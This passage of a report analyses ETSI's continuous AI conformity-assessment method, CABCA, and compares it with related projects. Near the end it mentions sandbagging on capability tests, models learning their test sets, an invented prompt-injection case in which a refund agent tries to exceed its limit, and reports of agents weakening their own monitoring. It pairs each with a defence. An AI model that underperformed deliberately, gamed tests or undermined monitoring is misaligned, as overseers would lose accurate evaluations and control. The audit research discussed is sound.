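A trial with known faults would be even more useful. Researchers could plant 20 different faults in a copy of the hiring software, such as a model that marks down women or a log that omits some applicants. One team would run CABCA and another a conventional audit, with neither told what the faults were. The researchers would then count the faults each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it worked. Even if a team found all 20, an exact 95% confidence interval would still allow for a method that misses up to 17% of such faults. But that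 result would be far better evidence than a certificate for a system whose faults nobody knew.

### Limits the developers acknowledge

Knoblauch and Großmann are more cautious about the method than ETSI. They report "significant limitations" for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and the training data stay on each device. The measurements would have to run on those devices too, which could place a heavy burden on users. Knoblauch and Großmann were working on a solution in 2023. ETSI assumes that the method works for any type of AI system and makes no exception for federated learning.

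They also acknowledge that the cloud version still needed people to assess evidence and translate requirements into measurements, and that it reduced some aspects of quality assessment "for the benefit of automation". They wanted to lessen these drawbacks in the machine learning version, but left its effectiveness and scalability for future work. The reduced quality assessment is the more worrying drawback, because a system can then pass without meeting the requirements that were hard to automate.

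ITEA adds practical constraints, including the need to build the measurements, have enough computing power to run them, and have an auditor review the scope and set-up. TS 104 008 does not require such an auditor for self-assessment.

Knoblauch and Großmann argue that continuous certification would let a company keep retraining its model without making its certificate obsolete, but only if the certification body accepts the method. They compare their approach with a certified medical product whose developers chose the best model and then locked it so that the verified product would not change. Locking the model is probably easier for a product that seldom needs retraining, but it does nothing about drift in the data.

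### Two related projects

Other researchers have reached similar designs from different starting points. *EMERALD* describes an EU-funded project on continuous certification of cloud services, which began in November 2023 and was due to last three years. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) propose an infrastructure for continuously auditing AI systems.

| | CABCA | EMERALD | AuditMAI |
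|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Laws and standards that apply to one AI system | Existing security catalogues for cloud services | Questions that an auditor wants to answer |
| Who chooses the metrics | Each provider | Users, from a shared repository with software that suggests matches | Auditors, who can also write their own queries |
| Main evidence | Technical records | Cloud settings, program code, written policies and AI models | Technical records and documentation |
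| State of testing | Cloud pilot; demonstration and proof of concept for machine learning | First versions of the tools; pilots in preparation in April 2025 | Partial prototype |

EMERALD keeps its metrics in a shared repository so that providers don't each have to invent their own. The metrics are not tied to one certification scheme, so a provider could use the same evidence on encryption for a German cloud-security catalogue and for a future AI scheme. Software called MARI compares the wording of requirements and ranks the metrics that might fit each one. Similar wording doesn't guarantee that a metric measures the right thing, so a person still needs to check the match.

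The project also covers written policies, which CABCA's measurements mostly leave out. Language models would extract evidence from these documents and link it to evidence from technical systems in a single database called the "certification graph". For example, if a policy requires encryption and a server does not use it, an auditor could see both facts together.

EMERALD's developers planned four pilots for 2025, three with cloud providers and one in finance. They also planned a proof of concept for AI certification schemes. In April 2025 they were still preparing the pilots, according to CORDIS's *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud*. The 2025 paper predicts a significant contribution to continuous certification based on "initial findings", but it presents a design and early software, with no pilot results.

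EMERALD also overlaps with the EU-SEC research. It uses Clouditor, the tool from the EU-SEC pilot, and one of its authors, Christian Banse, wrote a 2019 paper on the Audit API with Knoblauch. The two projects' agreement that continuous certification is feasible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues worked from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know how confident the system was about each type of information over time. In the other, small health companies stored patient data on a shared platform for research. Its auditors needed to know whether the software had checked patients' consent before using their data. Through workshops with the partners, the researchers arrived at four requirements for audit tools:

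- Identify the relevant evidence in every phase of the system's life.
- Collect it flexibly from different programs and file formats.
- Automate its collection, conversion and storage.
- Make it easy to analyse, including for people with little technical knowledge.

They knew of no set of tools that met all four. MLflow and similar products handle collection and automation fairly well, but they cover only the usual machine-learning records and offer only basic analysis. The 2023 demonstration used Kubeflow and MLflow, which supply the evidence that is easiest to get. The consent check at the health platform took place in a separate component, so a CABCA set-up connected only to MLflow could miss it.

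AuditMAI also lets auditors write new queries during an audit. Under CABCA, an auditor who begins to suspect, for instance, that a system treats older applicants unfairly has to wait for a new metric. It would be sensible for TS 104 008 to offer free queries alongside fixed measurements.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues also note that many popular fairness tools have the four-fifths rule built in, so a European company that installs one could adopt the 0.80 threshold without deciding to. Their own general requirements are based on only two projects, which is a small basis, and they acknowledge possible bias in how they selected and observed those projects. They left a full evaluation for later.

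### Use since January 2026

No organisation appears to have publicly documented using TS 104 008 on a working AI system. There also appears to be no certification scheme based on it, no independent pilot and no revised version. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to general-purpose models, but this is further work by the method's developers.

At least one vendor sells software for the method. Knogin's *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit*, a product page from May 2026, advertises a module that carries out the assessment cycle "end to end". The module runs a quick scan every week, a full assessment every month and a documentation check every quarter. It also starts an assessment after the kinds of event that ETSI lists as triggers. The page lists possible users, such as police forces and hospitals, but no actual customers or results.

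The module goes further than TS 104 008 in protecting evidence. It hashes every item and combines the hashes into one final fingerprint, but this protects against tampering by the provider only if an outsider holds a copy of the fingerprint.

Knogin's module scores every system against nine fixed criteria from an earlier ETSI report on testing, such as correctness and robustness. It seems to fall short of TS 104 008, which requires scoping and the approval of metrics, because Knogin describes neither. A hospital could buy the module, receive a good score on all nine criteria and still have no measurement for a legal requirement specific to its device.

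Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, calls the specification the "most authoritative new document in this space". Brown runs a firm that sells independent AI audits and argues that continuous assessment makes such audits necessary.

Brown also quotes a 2026 letter in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, said that few of a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds had continuous monitoring that could promptly detect drift or bias in their AI. Large financial companies are among the organisations best able to afford CABCA, so this suggests many potential users would have to build the monitoring first.

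The lack of documented use is weak evidence that companies have rejected the specification. It has been public for less than a year, and the AI Act's duties for hiring software do not begin until December 2027. A company that uses CABCA to assess itself does not have to announce it, so some may already be trying it privately.

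## What continuous measurement can and cannot establish

Even with accurate logs and large samples, a CABCA set-up would establish only what its metrics measure. How much it can establish depends on the assumption in clause 5.3.3 of TS 104 008 that people can consistently interpret the chosen standards, laws and ethical guidelines, and turn them into metrics and tests, "for any type of AI system".

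ETSI's scoping rules can exclude documents that yield no metrics, which makes this assumption easier to satisfy. The assumption may then hold for the remaining documents, but that is little evidence that it holds for the law as a whole.

The assumption that legal requirements can be turned into tests consistently is harder to defend, because it implies that two competent teams would turn the same law into roughly the same test. For the hiring software, three reasonable metrics gave one fail and two passes on the same data. It is much easier to defend the weaker assumption that almost any AI system has some legal requirements that a company can usefully measure.

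### From error rates to human oversight

| Requirement | How well it measures | What a program can measure | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Directly | Share of outputs that differ from checked answers | How many errors are acceptable |
| Quick response | Directly | Time from request to answer (latency) | How long a user can wait |
| No unwanted bias | By proxy | Gaps in outcomes between groups | Which groups and gaps matter, and what justifies a gap |
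| Robustness | By proxy | Loss of accuracy under chosen disturbances | Which disturbances represent real use |
| Adequate human oversight | Mostly a judgement | Whether an override works and how often people use it | Whether people would notice and stop a serious error |
| Acceptable residual risk | Mostly a judgement | Some of the frequencies and costs | Whether it is right to expose people to the risk |

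Error rates and latency suit CABCA well. If a toll operator compares 2,000 number-plate readings with the photographs, anyone who repeats the comparison should get about the same error rate. But the law does not set a limit even for these measures. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the AI Act's duties to ways of checking them, and points out that "appropriate accuracy" and "sufficient robustness" depend on the use and its risks.

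To assess robustness, a company has to measure a proxy for it. ETSI gives the example of a self-driving system that "performs reliably in adverse weather conditions". The company can measure precisely how often the system misses pedestrians in simulated rain, but the result may not hold for sleet at dusk. Buscemi and colleagues also distinguish resistance to attack, stability when the data change and behaviour as performance degrades, which need different tests. A single robustness score could easily hide a weakness in any of them.

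Another of ETSI's examples is a clear rationale for a credit-scoring decision. A program can count how many decisions come with a rationale, but it cannot readily check whether the applicant understands the rationale or whether it accurately describes what the model did.

Human oversight is even harder to measure. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish tests, which observe how a system behaves, from controls, which are procedures and safeguards that an assessor confirms are in place. Five of their seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. Such checks can establish that a stop button works, but not that a tired operator would press it. Counting overrides does not establish this either, because a low count may mean that the system is good or that nobody is paying attention.

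*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, takes a better approach. It credits human oversight only if someone has planted errors in a realistic workload and measured how reviewers respond. For example, a hospital might add 50 wrong results to the output of its image-reading software and find that doctors catch 40. It would also have to count how many correct results the doctors reject, since a doctor who rejects everything catches every error. The hospital must remove the planted results before they affect a patient. Someone would still have to decide whether missing one error in five is adequate, but they would have evidence of how the doctors perform. ETSI should require such a test wherever human review is the main safeguard.

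Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Measurement might show that a face-recognition system contributes to one wrongful arrest per 100,000 searches, but it cannot show that this rate is acceptable. ETSI drops a residual risk from the assessment once the organisation accepts it. Srivastava would keep it on record as an upper limit or an explicit unknown, "never silently zero", so that later readers can see what the organisation accepted.

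A company could leave matters of judgement to an audit of its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but a pass can also hide large differences in how mature its practices are. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, audited an invented operator of self-driving vehicles and then rated how mature each practice was, for example whether anyone monitored and improved it. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the audit's items, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the "high assurance" category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures illustrate the problem but do not estimate how real companies perform.

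### The case against a fixed fairness threshold

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, make the best argument that EU non-discrimination law resists metrics. They studied the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and of national courts and found that judges decide the main questions case by case:

- which people form the disadvantaged group, and with whom to compare them
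- how serious the harm is, and how large a disparity is too large
- which evidence counts, and whether the defendant can justify the disparity

Whether a court finds a gap between groups unlawful depends on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority, and the history of injustice in the country concerned. Wachter and colleagues argue that legislators deliberately avoided strict statistical thresholds so that courts could consider context, and that this flexibility is valuable. A developer who writes a threshold of 0.80 into a configuration file takes over part of the court's role and applies the same standard to every case.

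The problem extends to other fundamental rights. Privacy can conflict with accuracy, and there is no natural way to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) call "risk to fundamental rights" a vague concept in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, an analysis of the draft AI Act that ETSI lists as background reading. They expect little help from the Court of Justice, whose digital case law they find fragmented.

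Yet Mökander and colleagues also provide much of the reply. An audit needs a benchmark, and they warn that people will treat a rule as a box-ticking exercise if nobody can put it into practice. They welcome the Act's documentation duties because these expose design choices that would otherwise stay implicit. A company with no stated threshold still tolerates some disparity, but nobody outside can see how much or object to it. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) find in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that normative assumptions often remain implicit in the Court's reasoning as well as in fairness metrics.

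Wachter and colleagues themselves want more measurement. They write that without common procedures, flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity", which favours companies that pick whichever metric suits them. Discrimination by software is also harder to notice than discrimination by a person. A rejected borrower rarely sees how the system treated anyone else, so statistics may be the only way to discover a pattern.

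They propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted, once the applicants are divided into comparable sets. Suppose 400 women and 400 men apply to a bank for loans:

| Loan | Women approved | Men approved | Women's share of approvals | Women's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
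| Car | 70 of 100 | 210 of 300 | 25% | 25% |
| Business | 90 of 300 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 75% |
| All | 160 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 40% | 60% |

Overall, women are 40% of those approved and 60% of those refused. This disparity arises because more women applied for business loans, which the bank approves less often, and it disappears within each type of loan. The statistic does not determine whether the bank may compare applicants by loan type. If the bank made business loans harder to get without good reason, the overall gap may be the legally relevant one. Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts to receive the same kind of evidence in every case but remain free to interpret it.

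The two positions are compatible if a threshold only determines when a person must take a closer look. But CABCA turns the comparison into a conformity status. A regulator can use the finding that women's approval rate was at least 80% of men's, but that number cannot support the legal conclusion that the system conforms with non-discrimination law.

### What a pass can hide

#### Harms without a metric

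In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues recount that the taxi had no adequate record of where the pedestrian was, and that remote staff could not intervene in time. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, so the manoeuvre would have counted as a success on a metric of how reliably the taxi cleared the road.

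Harm can also occur when nothing malfunctions. A fraud detector might meet its accuracy target while the benefits office freezes payments for two months to everyone flagged, including the few flagged wrongly. Srivastava treats harm from a system that meets all its stated requirements as a separate category, which calls for evidence about the people affected because counting failures would not reveal it.

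ETSI counts incident reports as evidence, and a provider can add a metric after an incident, but by then someone may have been hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, says that loosely structured attempts to make a system fail are essential for finding new kinds of failure. CABCA has no step for this kind of testing. Adding even two days of it before each major release would be useful.

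#### Improving the number instead of the system

Mökander and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests. When CABCA measures ordinary use, a system that behaves well only during tests would eventually show up in the production logs. CABCA lacks this advantage when it relies on a test suite, as it must for any model that has not yet gone live.

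A metric can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of an image classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test each on 1,000 new images. If the required accuracy is 91%, a single version has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 97%. If the engineers release the version with the highest score, its report will very likely show a pass, although it is no better than the others. Retesting that version on fresh images would correct this.

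A system trained repeatedly towards a known test can learn the test without acquiring the ability it is meant to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies agree not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material. Auditors can also plant recognisable "canary" data in the material to help them detect later whether a model has trained on it.

Stakeholders approve CABCA's metrics in advance, so engineers know what to optimise. The sensible arrangement is to publish the metric and threshold but keep the test cases secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, recommending that auditors be free to define their own metrics, whereas under TS 104 008 the outside party works with the provider's metrics.

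#### Rare and severe failures

A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about three million for one in a million.

Continuous measurement can reach such numbers if the system stays the same and a program can recognise a failure. A system that handles 100,000 requests a day completes three million in a month. But the dangerous situation may be rare. If it occurs once in 100,000 requests, it will appear only about 30 times in those three million. Finding no failures would then show only that the system fails in fewer than about one in ten such situations.

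Averages create another blind spot. Srivastava breaks the expected loss per use into three factors:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Suppose half of all failures cause harm. A system that fails once in 100 uses, with €20 of damage per harmful failure, has an expected loss of €0.10 per use. A system that fails once in a million uses, with €200,000 of damage per harmful failure, has the same expected loss. A monthly error rate will probably reveal the first system's problem within days and show nothing wrong with the second for years. For severe or irreversible harms, Srivastava therefore requires at least one stress scenario, in which the organisation works out whether it could withstand a plausible disaster, however unlikely. TS 104 008 has no equivalent requirement.

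### General-purpose models

In their April 2026 chapter, *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, Knoblauch and Großmann proposed extending CABCA from high-risk systems to general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. The extension adds the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 covers documentation and transparency. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or the economy.

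The extended method keeps the original steps and adds thresholds for a model's capabilities. A single workflow for the model and the products built on it is attractive because a product's provider could then query current results about the model, as ETSI intends with its nested operationalization.

The documentation duties are easy to check automatically, since a program can detect whether a document exists. Thresholds are harder to justify for a general-purpose model, because ETSI requires a provider to justify each one by the system's intended use and setting, and such a model has no single intended use. The same model may translate a menu, write banking software and answer questions about toxic chemicals. A provider can set thresholds for the uses it foresees, but customers will keep finding others.

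Tests of dangerous capabilities also reverse the provider's usual incentive, because a model passes by scoring low, for example on a test of whether it can help make a weapon. A weak test therefore favours the provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that testers work hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and watch for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. A capability threshold in CABCA would need a minimum standard for how hard testers try, or a provider could pass by asking badly worded questions.

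Knoblauch and Großmann describe the result of continuous auditing as a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity or model compliance statement. For a high-risk system, an automatic update could not replace the signed EU declaration of conformity. The AI Act requires no such declaration for a general-purpose model, so a compliance statement for one would be voluntary.

### How often to check, and how long a result lasts

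*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the observation that the facts behind a claim change at different speeds, and it sets the frequency of checks accordingly:

| Speed of change | Examples | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, readiness for incidents | Deep assessment, for example once or twice a year |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Review when the event happens |
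| Fast | Model behaviour, configuration, drift, patterns of use | Continuous automated monitoring with alerts |

Independent auditors would combine the results and also consider how much risk each change creates. CABCA has automated measurement and event triggers, but its technical evidence mostly doesn't cover the slow-moving matters in the first row, which include many of the judgements about oversight and acceptable risk. The proposal covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally, whereas an organisation sets up CABCA for one system at a time.

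Auditing in this depth is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of its four assurance levels and $1 million or more at the next. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. A large AI developer could afford the lower levels, but a ten-person software firm could not. For smaller providers, a short yearly review by an outsider who interviews users and questions the metrics would be a reasonable compromise.

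Srivastava's R-BED, published in November 2026, deals with how long a result remains valid. Each piece of evidence has a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components it depends on, such as the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and data. When one of them changes, the effect depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component:

| Size of the change | Critical component | Relevant component | Peripheral component |
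|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor change | The organisation repeats the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major change | The evidence becomes invalid | The organisation repeats the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

Under R-BED, if the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the system has to review the authorisation. An unresolved claim does not count as safe. TS 104 008 has no such rule, so it is unclear whether a robustness test from February still supports a "compliant" status in April. Under R-BED, the test would no longer be valid if the company had replaced the model in March, but it would probably remain valid if the company had only changed the colour of a button.

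The scheme relies on the organisation to list dependencies honestly and to decide what counts as "major". Many small patches can also add up to a large change without triggering a retest, a gap that Srivastava acknowledges. His only worked example is invented, and nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Still, expiry dates and lists of dependencies would fit easily into CABCA's machine-readable file and seem worth adding even before anyone has proved the rest of the method.

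### Agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, often over many steps, so checking only its final answer can miss important actions. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent can make refunds up to a limit. Testers hide instructions in documents that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 attempts it tries to exceed the limit. Its reply to the customer can still look normal, so the agent would pass a metric that scores only replies.

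R-BED therefore examines the whole sequence of actions against a list of what the agent may do, which actions it can reverse and when a person must approve. The company in the example adds a payment-server check that the agent cannot override. The agent still attempts forbidden refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts succeeds. Srivastava calculates that the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, so the company runs only a limited pilot.

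CABCA could include metrics of this kind, but its triggers for a new assessment cycle should include any change to an agent's tools, permissions or memory. Even with the same model, an agent can become much more dangerous if someone gives it access to a bank account or lets it delegate work to other agents.

Reports in 2026 of AI agents weakening their own monitoring are a strong reason to collect evidence in a way the assessed system cannot alter. For the refund agent, the payment server should record each attempted refund, and the agent should be unable to edit that record, the measurement script or the thresholds. ETSI allows only authorised staff to access stored assessment results, but it sets no comparable rule for the logs an agent produces while it works.
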